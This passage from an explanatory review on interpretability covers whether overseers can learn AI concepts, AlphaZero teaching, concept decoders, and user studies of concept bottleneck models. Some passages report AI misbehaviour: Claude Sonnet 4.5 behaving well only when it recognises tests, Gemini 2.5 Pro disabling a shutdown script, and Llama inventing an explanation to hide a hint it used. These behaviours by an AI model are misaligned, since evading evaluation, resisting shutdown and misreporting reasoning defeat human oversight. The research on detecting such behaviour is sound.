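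Some descriptions that would mislead a person still passed this test. Gemma had learned a new word for single-sentence answers, and it offered "lack" as a synonym. When Hewitt and colleagues asked it for a "lack answer", its average response shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, had never seen the new word, but its median response went from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym. An overseer told that a model was giving "lack" answers would be unlikely to think of brevity. Plug-in evaluation shows that a description works on a model, but only a test with people can show whether it helps them predict what the model will do.

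Others have extended the method. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) found that new words did better than LoRA, which retrains a model by adding a small number of weights, when both used the same data and settings. When they asked a model about a new word, it occasionally answered with other words it had invented, which an overseer would also have to decipher. *Concept Tokens* (2026) trains the new embedding on texts that define a concept, such as the Wikipedia article on the Eiffel Tower, instead of on examples of the desired behaviour.

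In the experiments with seven concepts, Gemma could read the new words but not write them, which limits their use as a shared language. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) gives a few examples of a small vision-language model writing invented nouns it had learned, mostly with the correct singular or plural form.

### Whether long descriptions are enough

One objection to new words is that people often extend their knowledge by combining words they already have, so a long enough description should suffice. Hewitt and colleagues concede that such a description may exist for any concept, but they reply that long descriptions are cumbersome and hard to combine, just as describing a house every time would be harder than saying "house". This defends new words as a convenience, which is a weaker claim than the title of their paper, *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*.

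In the experiments with seven concepts, Gemma answered twelve questions about each new word, and a Gemini model condensed the answers into a description. These descriptions closed 83 percent of the gap on average, compared with 92 percent for the new words and 39 percent for the best single-word synonyms.

The new words outperformed the descriptions overall because of a single concept, frequent use of the word "like". On that concept, the new word closed 103 percent of the gap and the description closed 32 percent. On the other six concepts, the new words averaged 90 percent and the descriptions 92. These averages are rough because some scores exceed 100, where the model overshot the examples. English can also express that concept, as "use 'like' a lot", but the two models failed to come up with this description.

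All seven concepts came from people, so people unsurprisingly have words for them. Hewitt and colleagues also tested a less familiar concept, answers to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. The new word succeeded 67 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for putting five examples in the prompt. This concept is closer to one that only machines have, but the experiment compared the new word with examples rather than a description, and a good description might have matched it.

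### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

In a public debate in September 2023, transcribed as *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie pointed out that researchers had found known chess concepts in AlphaZero but no new ones. He asked how anyone could find concepts outside human knowledge. Lucius Bushnaq replied that AlphaZero plays well in positions it has never seen, so it can't just be storing answers and must contain structure that has a short description. People once didn't know the fast Fourier transform, a quick way to split a signal into frequencies, and learned it when someone worked it out. Segerie objected that some chess knowledge, such as how to play particular endgames, may be memorisation with no shorter description.

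A month later, Schut and her colleagues released the first version of their AlphaZero study, which addressed Segerie's question directly. The journal version is *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025).

AlphaZero chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. For each position, the search yields a preferred sequence of moves and others that it rates lower. Schut and colleagues looked for a direction v in the network's activations that separates the preferred sequence from a worse one. Write z_t⁺ for the activation after t moves of the preferred sequence, and z_t⁻ for the activation after t moves of the worse one. They solve

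minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v·z_t⁺ ≥ v·z_t⁻ for every t ≤ T

where T is the length of the sequence and ‖v‖₁ adds up the sizes of the entries of v. Keeping this sum small leaves most entries at zero, which helps to exclude irrelevant information. (A v made up entirely of zeros would also satisfy the inequality, so the search has to rule that out.) The concept is then whatever AlphaZero's plan increases. If the plan is to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

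Many directions would fit a single pair of sequences, so Schut and colleagues added worse sequences that branch off from the preferred one after a move or two. They ignored pairs that AlphaZero rated about equally. They searched in two late layers, where activations from AlphaZero's own games spanned more independent directions than activations from human games. This suggested that those layers might contain something human games lacked.

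Schut and colleagues then filtered the directions. For each one, they collected positions that exemplified it and showed them to another AI player that hadn't learned the concept. They kept the direction only if this helped the player learn to handle similar positions. They reported in the first version of their paper that this removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. A second filter kept only directions with information specific to AlphaZero's games, and removed 27.1 percent of the rest. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both filters.

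In one position that illustrates a surviving concept, White has its queen and rooks near a weakened black king. Most players would use a rook to capture a pawn or piece on that side and attack. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen and slowly regroups on the other side of the board, which is the only way to keep its advantage. Schut and colleagues roughly describe the concept as manoeuvres that span the whole board, but say that such labels oversimplify. They therefore taught with examples, which needed no new words.

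The four students were top grandmasters who had all won world titles. Each first tried to solve a set of puzzles, then saw AlphaZero's moves for them, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The share of moves that matched AlphaZero's rose from 0 to 42 percent for the first player, 33 to 58 for the second, 25 to 42 for the third and 38 to 44 for the fourth.

These percentages are consistent with 12 puzzles per round for the first three players and 16 for the fourth. If those counts are right, the fourth player improved by one puzzle, and the four players together went from 13 to 24 correct out of 52.

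No player took both rounds without the teaching, so some of the gain may have other causes. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have got used to the format. They may also have learned only to distrust the obvious attacking move, which is more of a hint than a concept. The player with the lowest first score gained most and the one with the highest gained least, as one would expect if luck affected the first scores. The study could have included a control group that saw AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions between the two rounds.

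Still, all four players improved, and their comments suggested that they understood AlphaZero's plans. The best human experts can therefore plausibly learn some of a machine's concepts from a few examples. The study gives much less reason to expect this of ordinary experts or lay users. It tested whether people could predict a model's choices, a skill that could help an overseer decide when to rely on the model, but it did not involve looking for faults in AlphaZero.

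It's also unclear how new the concepts were. Schut and colleagues say AlphaZero's concepts often combine known ones in ways that break with traditional chess principles. They suspect that people develop fixed ideas about which concepts matter in which positions, and that AlphaZero is more flexible. If so, the grandmasters may mostly have learned when to use ideas they already had, and a long explanation in ordinary chess terms might have taught them much of that.

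### Teaching through dialogue

Ayonrinde also regards interpretability as two-way communication and proposes two ways to use a model's representations to teach people new concepts. Pre-Explanation Learning, as its name suggests, teaches people the concepts before giving them the explanation. Mechanistic Socratic Explanation is named after Socrates, who taught by asking questions.

Kim and colleagues propose that the model itself do the teaching, an approach they call agentic interpretability. During a conversation, a language model infers what the user knows and where she is confused, then offers explanations without waiting for the right question. For example, a language model with AlphaZero's skill at chess might notice that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions. It could give a concept a name such as "super_chess_37", set puzzles on it and answer the player's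 questions.

They propose testing what the player has learned by showing her new positions and asking whether the concept applies. This works only if the model can supply the right answers. Otherwise, they would measure performance on a task, such as whether her chess rating goes up. Either test requires many people because conversations differ and learners start with different knowledge, so they suggest using language models in place of people during development. The forum post *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* goes further and proposes training the explaining model on how well people, or a language model in their place, perform with its help.

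Kim and colleagues say that conversation may be the wrong way to learn from a deceptive model. For safety-critical uses, such as audits for hidden goals, they think methods that inspect the network directly may be better. They also suggest combining the two, with researchers changing a model's activations while it explains what is happening, much as neurosurgeons talk to patients during brain surgery. A deceptive model would then have to keep its story consistent with evidence that the researchers can see. No experiment has tested this yet.

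Even honest models can teach poorly. Kim and colleagues point out that models often can't explain why they do well or badly, just as native speakers can't always explain the grammar they use. A model may not mention that it handles long documents badly. Dialogue therefore seems better suited to learning a skill from a model than to finding the model's faults.

### Whether the two sets of concepts will converge

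If models come to share people's concepts as they improve, overseers could avoid learning new ones. The argument for expecting this convergence is that the overlap has grown quickly. Within a few years, language models went from writing barely coherent paragraphs to writing competent code and poetry, and the trend may continue with larger models and more data.

Hewitt and colleagues think the gap between human and machine concepts will widen instead. Changing one meaningless word in a prompt can still change a model's answer drastically, for reasons that people can't follow. Systems that outperform people will also, by definition, do things that people don't know how to do. Both sides could be partly right, since the number of concepts that people and machines share can grow while the number that only machines have grows faster.

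The evidence from chess is mixed. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* documents that AlphaZero arrived at many human concepts through self-play alone, which suggests that some concepts are useful enough for any good player to find them.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy in its early layers, but accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 percent in deeper layers. They describe the deeper representations as alien. However, accuracy may fall simply because the deeper layers have to produce a move and can discard facts about the position that no longer affect it.

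The "lack" experiment also raises the possibility that models converge with one another but not with people. Gemma and Gemini both come from Google, so they may have learned from similar data.

Studies of single networks can't show what will happen as models grow. But an overseer has to work with the model she has now, and even the studies that most support convergence find that people and models share many but not all concepts.

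### Concept frustration

An overseer can't learn everything a model represents, so it would help to know where her own concepts fall short. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, propose a way to find out. They imagine a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by two concepts, distance to the North Pole and distance to the South Pole. She expects one to grow as the other shrinks. But if she dives into the ocean, she gets closer to both, which she can't explain because she lacks the concept of depth.

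They call a missing concept frustrating if its relations to two known concepts conflict with how those two relate to each other. To measure this, they train a CBM on the known concepts and an SAE on the same activations, so that each known concept and each SAE feature has a direction. They then compute how similar the directions are, from −1 to 1. An ordinary classifier trained on the same task tells them how much to weight each part of the activation, based on how strongly it affects the answer in uncertain cases. Two known concepts, 1 and 2, are frustrated by feature j if

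sign(Z₁₂) ≠ sign(S₁ⱼ × S₂ⱼ)

where Z₁₂ is the similarity between the two concepts, and S₁ⱼ and S₂ⱼ are their similarities to the feature. Suppose Z₁₂ is −0.6 and feature 4,112 has similarities of −0.5 and −0.7 to the two concepts. The product is +0.35, which has the opposite sign to −0.6, so the feature frustrates the pair by 0.35. The score for a pair is the largest such value for any feature, and the average over all pairs is the score for the whole list of concepts.

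Three quantities can all be negatively correlated with one another without anything being wrong, though Parisini and colleagues call this a contradiction. A high score is a reason to look for a missing concept but doesn't prove that there is one.

They also work out how much a missing concept can hurt. In a simplified setting where all relations are linear and all quantities follow bell curves, the best accuracy that anyone can reach with the known concepts alone is

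½ + (1/π) · arctan √((T₁ + 2T₂ + T₃) / (T₄ + σ²)).

T₁ is the information in the known concepts. T₂ measures whether the missing concepts push the answer in the same direction as the known ones or against them, and frustration acts mainly through this term. T₃ is the part of the missing information that the known concepts reveal indirectly, T₄ is the rest, and σ² is noise. If T₁ = 1, T₃ = 0.1, T₄ = 1 and there is no noise, accuracy can reach 79 percent when T₂ is 0.3, but only 70 percent when T₂ is −0.3.

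In 600 simulated datasets, frustration made CBMs less accurate and worse at predicting the known concepts. An ordinary classifier did about equally well whether the missing concepts supported or opposed the known ones, so the task itself had not become harder.

Parisini and colleagues then tried two real tasks. In the first, the CBM detected sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines using concepts for positive and negative sentiment, but not for intensity of sentiment. In the second, it told gulls from terns using white upperparts and a gull-like shape, but not a solid wing pattern. Frustration fell in both tasks when they added the missing concept. The evidence is thin, with p-values just under 0.05 from ten overlapping splits of each dataset. They had also picked the missing concepts themselves, and both were familiar to people. If the method flagged an unfamiliar concept, the overseer would know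 which SAE feature to study but would still have to find out what it means.

### What teaching would cost

The SAE that Stevens and colleagues trained on bird photographs had 24,576 features for one layer of one model. At ten minutes per feature, a person would need about 4,100 hours, or two years of full-time work, to learn them all. The next model might have different features. People may also be unable to use more than a few concepts at once when they judge a case, however many they have learned.

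Filtering would reduce the work. If the two AlphaZero filters removed the same share of these features, about 430 would be left. Studying them would take about 72 hours, a reasonable amount of training for a professional. But those filters selected concepts that helped an AI player choose good moves. An overseer needs the concepts involved in the model's faults, and a filter for general usefulness could easily discard the feature behind a rare fault.

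An overseer could instead learn the model's concepts as she needs them, for example by studying only the features that are active when the model gets something wrong. This would suit diagnosis, where she already has a fault to explain, but it wouldn't help her detect a fault she has no reason to suspect.

An AI overseer might learn thousands of unfamiliar concepts much faster than a person. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) develops predictive models for AI agents to read. It reports that agents performed better on later tasks when these models scored higher on tests of how well an agent could interpret them. Language models ran those tests, and it's unclear how well the scores reflect what people would understand. People would still have to check the AI overseer's conclusions, and to do that they would need to learn its concepts or have them translated into their own.

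## The view that only measured help counts

Learning a model's concepts takes a lot of work, and an overseer may be able to do her job without them. Most people don't know how a smoke alarm detects smoke, but they still leave the house when it goes off. Supporters of the third view judge interpretability tools by what users achieve with them. They can accept that familiar concepts sometimes help, but they want experiments to show when.

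One reason for this view is that people are poor judges of explanations. When Kim and her colleagues scrambled a network, some of its saliency maps barely changed and still looked reasonable. Testing whether those maps helped people catch errors would probably have revealed the problem.

### Uplift and baselines

Written as a formula, where S is the overseer's score on a task, a tool's uplift is

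U = S(with the tool) − S(without it)

Suppose a model has classified 10,000 bird photographs and got 500 wrong, and an overseer has time to check 100. If she picks them at random, she will find about 5 errors. If she checks the 100 photographs on which feature 4,112 is most active, she finds 40, an uplift of about 35. But classifiers usually also output confidence scores. If the 100 least confident answers include 38 errors, the feature's uplift over that method is only 2. Combining the two methods might find 55 errors, 17 more than the confidence scores alone.

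The most useful baseline is whatever the overseer would otherwise do, which here is probably to use the confidence scores. She can measure how much a name helps in the same way. If she finds 40 errors with the unlabeled feature and 45 when the tool also labels it "striped chest", the label helps her find 5 more errors on this task.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether single neurons, the individual units of a language model's network, could detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. An overseer who has labelled examples should therefore probably train a classifier. If the harm is new, she may have no examples yet, and the neurons could be her best option.

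### Pragmatic interpretability

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind has given up on reverse-engineering whole networks, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team now starts from a long-term goal, such as detecting deception in future AI systems, and chooses a proxy task, a test on today's models that should track progress towards that goal. It tries simple methods first, such as reading a model's written reasoning, and develops new ones only when those fail.

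The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and measured progress by how accurately the SAEs could reconstruct activations from few features. They could not say how small the reconstruction error had to be, or what a smaller error would let anyone do. They learned far more by trying SAEs on actual tasks. SAEs were good at finding unexpected things inside models, but simpler methods tended to work better when researchers already knew what they were looking for.

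Nanda and colleagues take their main example from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to zero because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. A team led by Jack Lindsey derived a direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations to make the model less aware that it was being tested. The rate of misaligned behaviour then rose to about 8 percent. The team had only a very incomplete understanding of the model's internals, and sparse autoencoders did not beat this simple method.

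This is a good argument against waiting for full understanding, but a weaker one against shared concepts, since the researchers needed the concept "this is a test" to choose the prompts. Nanda and colleagues also consider whether the direction contained something related to misalignment, so that subtracting it caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. They doubt it, but the rate would be 8 percent either way, so ruling it out requires some idea of what the direction represents.

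In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the DeepMind team told it that shutdown did, it always complied, so the team didn't need to look inside the network. A tool that reads activations would have had to beat this simple method to provide any uplift.

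Nanda and colleagues still value understanding, and think that tasks can test it. For example, researchers who claim to know why a model deceives people could look for a small change to the prompt that stops the deception. But Nanda and colleagues want behavioural evidence, so they would trust a feature that merely has a convincing label less than a direction that makes a model blackmail people more often.

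Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team used to aim mainly at fully understanding networks, and now favours research that is likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. As reading a model's reasoning becomes less effective, tools that read activations add more by comparison, even if the tools themselves don't improve.

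Lindsey also cites a growing need to investigate incidents, such as cyberattacks by AI systems on real targets, and to explain their causes to the public. Few people could follow an explanation in terms of numbered features, so these explanations need to use familiar concepts.

### Training a tool to be useful

If the goal is usefulness, researchers can train a tool for it directly. Jacob Steinhardt calls this end-to-end interpretability. In *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, he suggests picking a task that an AI assistant can do well only if it has learned something important about another model's internals, such as finding the neurons that turn a behaviour off. Researchers would then train the assistant on a lot of data and design it so that people can extract what it has learned. He values short lists of active features because people can inspect them.

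Huang, Choi and colleagues, including Steinhardt, built an assistant of this kind in *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025). It answers questions about Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, and has two parts.

The encoder reads Llama's activation at each token, which is a word or piece of a word. The activation a is a list of 4,096 numbers. The encoder has 32,768 directions, which Huang and colleagues call concepts. It computes how far the activation points along each of them, keeps the 16 highest values and sets the rest to zero. It then turns the result back into 4,096 numbers:

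a′ = W_emb · TopK(W_enc · a + b)

W_enc contains the directions, b adjusts the values, TopK keeps the 16 highest, and W_emb turns those back into a list that a language model can take as input.

The decoder is a copy of Llama with a small number of added weights. It receives a′ and a question in English, and writes an answer. It isn't given the original activation, so it has to work from the 16 concepts. These concepts have to be useful for many questions because the encoder produces them without access to the question.

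Nobody tells the encoder which concepts to use. Huang and colleagues took passages of web text and cut each into three pieces of 16 tokens. Llama reads the first two pieces, the encoder compresses its activations on the second, and the decoder tries to predict the third. Training adjusts both parts to minimise

L = −Σₜ log p(sₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁, E(a))

where sₜ is token t of the third piece and E(a) is what the encoder passes on. The loss is low when the decoder gives the real text a high probability, so the encoder learns directions that help with prediction. An SAE, by contrast, learns directions that help to rebuild the activation. Huang and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about what Llama assumes about its user, such as the user's marital status. A separate automated process wrote descriptions of the concepts afterwards, based on the text that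 activated them most.

Some of these concepts would puzzle a person. In one example, a user asked Llama about hormonal imbalances, and Llama had information suggesting that the user was male. The descriptions of the relevant concepts mentioned the names "Jeff" and "Luis". The decoder can apparently infer from these names that the user is male, but an overseer might think that the user was called Luis. Huang and colleagues say that the concepts would be legible to people by design if the decoder were a person, but that their decoder is only a very rough substitute for one. They also added known concepts to Llama's activations and checked whether the descriptions of the closest directions matched. Descriptions of SAE features matched better on average, so training concepts to be useful to a decoder did not make them the most readable.

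Their other tests mostly concern detection. In one, they asked Llama for large prime numbers that it didn't know, and gave it a "top-secret shortcut" containing the answer. When they asked whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to invent a clever mathematical trick. With the encoder removed and the whole activation as input, the decoder revealed the hint much more often than Llama did, but only slightly more often than LatentQA, an earlier method that also uses the whole activation. The versions limited to a list of concepts did worse than both methods. An overseer could also have found the hint by reading the user's message, but the comparison doesn't include that baseline.

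The list did better on some jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving harmful answers. When the prompt presented a harmful request as part of a dream, the decoder with 16 concepts recognised the harmful content half the time, while every other method scored under 30 percent. But on a more complicated jailbreak, removing the list more than tripled the decoder's score.

An overseer can also use the list to check the decoder's answers, which is closer to diagnosis. Llama's usual explanation for refusing harmful requests is user safety, but about half of the decoder's answers mentioned legal liability. For 48 of 50 such requests, the description of one of the most active concepts included legal contexts. That description also included full stops and future events, so the concept may be active on many harmless requests too.

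The evidence is stronger for Llama's tendency to rank 9.11 as greater than 9.9. The decoder mentioned times and dates about 30 percent of the time, and date-related concepts were among the most active in over 90 percent of cases. As a date, 9.11 does come after 9.9, and earlier research had found that suppressing date-related neurons corrects the error. Here an overseer can use the familiar concept to see what is going wrong, which an alarm alone would not show.

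### Alarms without meaning

In the bird example, 60 of the 100 photographs that the overseer checked because of feature 4,112 were false alarms. She can identify them by looking at the birds. A safety researcher whose alarm goes off when a model reports that it has finished a month's work may have no such check. It would help her to know whether the alarm reacted to a faked test or to an unusual file name.

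Supporters of the third view can reply that this can be measured too. Researchers could give some overseers an alarm and others the same alarm with an explanation, then count how many real alarms each group acts on and how many false ones it dismisses. A plausible but wrong explanation could even persuade an overseer to dismiss a real alarm.

This reply is less convincing when someone, like the applicant for benefits, is owed a reason. Researchers could measure how often applicants overturn wrong refusals, but people who think every applicant deserves a reason will not accept any score as a substitute.

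An alarm can also work in tests and fail elsewhere. If feature 4,112 tracks water, it will flag a gull on a lake that the model mislabels as a duck, but miss a duck on a lawn that the model mislabels as something else. An overseer who knows what the feature tracks can predict this failure. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that does very well on a benchmark but misses strategic deception, because it reacts only to explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports their approach, warns that the more researchers optimise for a proxy task, the more likely it is to drift from the real goal. Their remedy is to keep testing tools on different kinds of data and to replace proxy tasks that no longer track the goal. But choosing which differences to test is easier with some idea of what the tool detects.

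Tests also measure help only with the faults they contain. Researchers can plant faults in a model to see whether a tool finds them, but they have to think of those faults first. The work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 began when Lindsey's team wondered what would happen if they made the model think it was in real use. According to Nanda and colleagues, Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful during research. Measured help may therefore be more useful for judging finished tools than for deciding where to look for faults.

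*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* goes further and argues that researchers who pursue a score will neglect understanding. This would be a smaller loss if full understanding were out of reach, as Nanda and colleagues suspect. Cammarata disputes that it is out of reach in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He reports that with ordinary improvements to the design of an early image model, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in its last layer become easy to interpret. He presents his wider claims about neural networks as a working hypothesis. If he is right, overseers could understand what neurons represent with much less effort than most researchers assumed, but they would still need to find out whether that understanding helps.

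### When the overseer is an AI

Uplift is much easier to measure when the overseer is an AI, because researchers can run the AI on thousands of cases with and without a tool. They should test the AI that will do the overseeing, since the cartoon robot experiment suggests that results for people may not apply to AIs.

An AI overseer may also not need human concepts, and "Luis" could be as useful to it as "male". Human language can still be a convenient format. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report that AI auditors with plain-language readouts of activations did better than baselines.

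A person still has to decide how far to trust the AI overseer. She could treat it as another alarm and rely on its record, but a record is weak evidence about rare faults. An overseer that catches all of 300 planted faults could still miss about 1 percent of similar ones (the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval), and it might miss far more of a kind that nobody planted. It may also have the same blind spots as the model it checks, particularly if it is a modified copy of that model, as the decoder built by Huang and colleagues is.

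The overseer can learn more by checking the AI's reasons for individual findings, but only if the AI gives them in terms she understands. Researchers therefore need to measure both how much a tool helps the AI and how much the AI then helps the overseer. A tool could help the AI find many more faults and still not help the overseer, if she can't tell which of the AI's reports to believe.

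## Whether people judge better when explanations use their concepts

Most experiments that give people explanations in familiar concepts concern one task, deciding when to rely on a model. Participants see a case and the model's answer, with or without an explanation, and then give their own answer. (Studies in which people look for a model's faults come later.)

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) ran two such experiments in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* In one, 363 participants judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 participants judged which of two sparrow species a bird belonged to. Each person judged ten cases and never learned which answers were right. The concept bottleneck models (CBMs) had only six concepts each, such as "time pressure" and "reply request" for the emails and "striped chest" and "white throat"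 for the birds.

Participants worked in one of four groups. The first had no help, and the second saw only the model's answer. The third also saw which of the six concepts the model had detected. The fourth could switch those concepts on or off and watch the answer change. The groups gave the right answer this often:

| What participants saw | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the model | 76% | 73% |
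| The model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| The answer and the concepts | 83% | 82% |
| The answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5 percent of the time (p < .05). With the emails, all three groups that had help did significantly better than the unaided group. With the sparrows, only the two groups that saw concepts did. This doesn't show that the concepts made the difference, because no group with concepts did significantly better than the group that saw only the answer in either experiment, so the extra 2 to 4 points could be luck.

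The groups with concepts also did little better than the 80 percent they would have scored by accepting all the model's answers. Bogani and colleagues chose the cases so that the model was right on eight of each participant's ten.

To see where a gain comes from, it helps to split the score into two parts:

S = qA + (1 − q)R

Here q is the share of cases the model gets right. A is how often people are right in those cases, and R is how often they are right when the model is wrong. If the model is usually right, people can improve their score just by accepting more of its answers, which raises A. An overseer whose job is to catch mistakes needs a higher R.

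With the emails, R was 55 percent for participants who saw only the answer and 68 percent for those who also saw the concepts, a barely significant difference (p = .047). Since q was 0.8, this adds 0.2 × 13 = 2.6 points to the total score, which is about the whole difference in total score between the two groups. The concepts therefore seem to have helped people notice errors. But each participant saw only two emails that the model had misjudged, from a pool of six, so the result depends heavily on those few emails.

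The sparrows showed no such effect. No group did significantly better than another when the model was wrong. When it was right, unaided participants scored 74 percent, those who saw only its answer scored 85 percent, and those who saw concepts scored about 90 percent.

Bogani and colleagues conclude that CBMs are most likely to help when people find the task hard and the concepts are easy to identify. The sparrow experiment had both features, yet CBMs helped people catch errors most clearly in the email experiment, where the task was familiar and the concepts were vague. This may be because most people already know what a fraudulent email looks like, so once they see that the model has misread an email, they can work out the right answer themselves. A person who sees that the model has missed a sparrow's striped chest may still not know which species has one.

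### Whether editing concepts helps

Participants who could edit the concepts mostly used the feature as intended. In the sparrow experiment, they changed 33 percent of the concepts the model had got wrong and 5 percent of those it had got right. For the emails, the figures were 22 and 9 percent.

Editing an email's concepts made no difference to accuracy. In the sparrow experiment, participants were right 88 percent of the time when they edited at least one concept and 79 percent when they edited none. But in both experiments, about a third of the people who could edit never did. When Bogani and colleagues left these people out of the sparrow results, the editing group's accuracy rose from 83 to 86 percent, which was significantly higher than the 79 percent of the group that saw only the answer (p = .049).

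This comparison suffers from self-selection, because people who bother to edit concepts may also look harder at the birds. The answer-only group presumably included careless people too, but they had nothing to edit, so nobody could identify and exclude them. The averages imply that the 30 people who never edited a sparrow's concepts scored about 77 percent, no better than the answer-only group, even though they saw the concepts like the editors did. They may have been less careful.

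Bogani and colleagues acknowledge the problem but doubt that it explains the whole gain, because excluding the same kind of people did not improve the email results. This is weak evidence, because effort may matter more when the task is unfamiliar. The fairer comparison keeps everyone in their randomly assigned group, and there the 4-point advantage over the answer-only group was far from significant (p = .637).

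Attention checks may have distorted the sparrow results in the other direction. Of the 196 people who failed one, 130 were in the unaided group and 9 were in the group with editable concepts. The checks were hidden in the on-screen text, which people without help from the model had less reason to read. If the checks also removed careless people, the unaided participants who remained were unusually attentive, and the results may understate how much the model helped.

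Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, had already found little benefit from editing. They split 104 people, mostly university staff and students, into eight groups of 13 and asked them to play blackjack with a CBM that suggested moves. Its concepts included the total value of the player's cards. One version of the model was almost always right, and another misread some of the cards.

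Seeing the concepts helped. With the accurate model, players chose the best move 91.0 percent of the time if they saw concepts and 84.6 percent if they saw only the suggestion. With the inaccurate model, the figures were 81.4 and 78.1 percent. The difference was significant (p = .042), but on a one-tailed test, which is easier to pass because it tests only for an improvement. Editing added no significant gain, and only 23 of the 52 players who could edit did so.

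Their other experiment involved 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology. Each looked at ten skin images and decided whether they showed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model used 22 clinical concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale". All the doctors could edit these concepts, and seven did. Those seven were right 78.6 percent of the time, compared with 78.0 percent for the other five. Twelve people are too few to reveal a small benefit. And since every doctor saw the concepts, the experiment can't show whether the concepts themselves helped.

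These results are less encouraging than those of Koh and colleagues, whose program corrected concepts from recorded labels and made the model much more accurate. The doctors' edits mostly made the concept values more accurate, but they rarely improved the model's answer. In the group that saw only concepts, 82 edits changed the answer 12 times. Furby and colleagues suspect that people and the model rely on different concepts to reach an answer. If so, a doctor may correct a concept she considers decisive, such as "scale", and find that it has little weight in the model, even if the word means the same thing in both cases.

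Bogani and colleagues also blame the controls. Players had to use a slider from 0 to 1 to edit yes-or-no facts, such as whether the dealer's card was worth ten, and it's unclear what a setting of 0.6 would mean.

Editing may work better when the user is the authority on the concepts. A doctor can be wrong about a lesion, but nobody knows a person's interests better than that person. Furby and colleagues cite a system that recommends documents based on a list of a person's interests. Its recommendations became 20 to 47 percent more accurate when people edited their lists.

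### Agreement and trust

An explanation can make people trust a model more without improving their decisions. Furby and colleagues measured trust by how often people agreed with the model. In blackjack, players agreed with it more often when they saw concepts, and they also made better choices. Players also agreed with it more in games where they edited concepts, but those who edited chose better moves only if they had the inaccurate model. With the accurate model, they did no better than players who left the concepts alone, which Furby and colleagues take as a sign of misplaced trust.

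The doctors' trust was misplaced in a different way. When they left the concepts alone, they agreed with the model 82 percent of the time, although it was right about only 70 percent of the images. When they edited a concept, they agreed with its original answer 66 percent of the time. Furby and colleagues conclude that editing brought the doctors' trust closer to the model's accuracy. But doctors may edit mainly when they already disagree with the answer, in which case their doubt would have caused the editing, not the reverse.

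Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) ran a larger study of trust, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*. They built a model that detects features dermatologists use, such as grey patterns, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two signs of it. Fourteen dermatologists had labelled 3,611 images to train the model. Then 116 clinicians diagnosed images of melanomas and harmless moles in three phases. They worked alone in the first phase, saw the model's diagnosis in the second, and in the third also saw the features it had detected, their locations and its confidence.

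The diagnosis alone raised the clinicians' accuracy from 66.2 to 72.3 percent. Adding explanations raised it to 73.2 percent, which was not a significant further improvement (p = .34). But the explanations raised the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12 percent and their trust in the model by 18 percent, both clearly significant.

Part of this trust may come from seeing a model give the reasons one would have given oneself. In the first phase, the clinicians had picked the features behind their own diagnoses from the same list that the model used. Chanda and colleagues measured the overlap between a clinician's features and the model's as

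D = 2b / (m + n)

where the clinician picked m features, the model picked n, and b were on both lists. If the clinician picked two, the model picked three and they shared one, D is 2/5, or 0.4. The average overlap between a clinician and the model was 0.27. Between two clinicians it was 0.28, so the model's reasons resembled a clinician's about as much as a colleague's would. Neither figure is high. People with the same training and the same list of concepts often gave different reasons for the same image.

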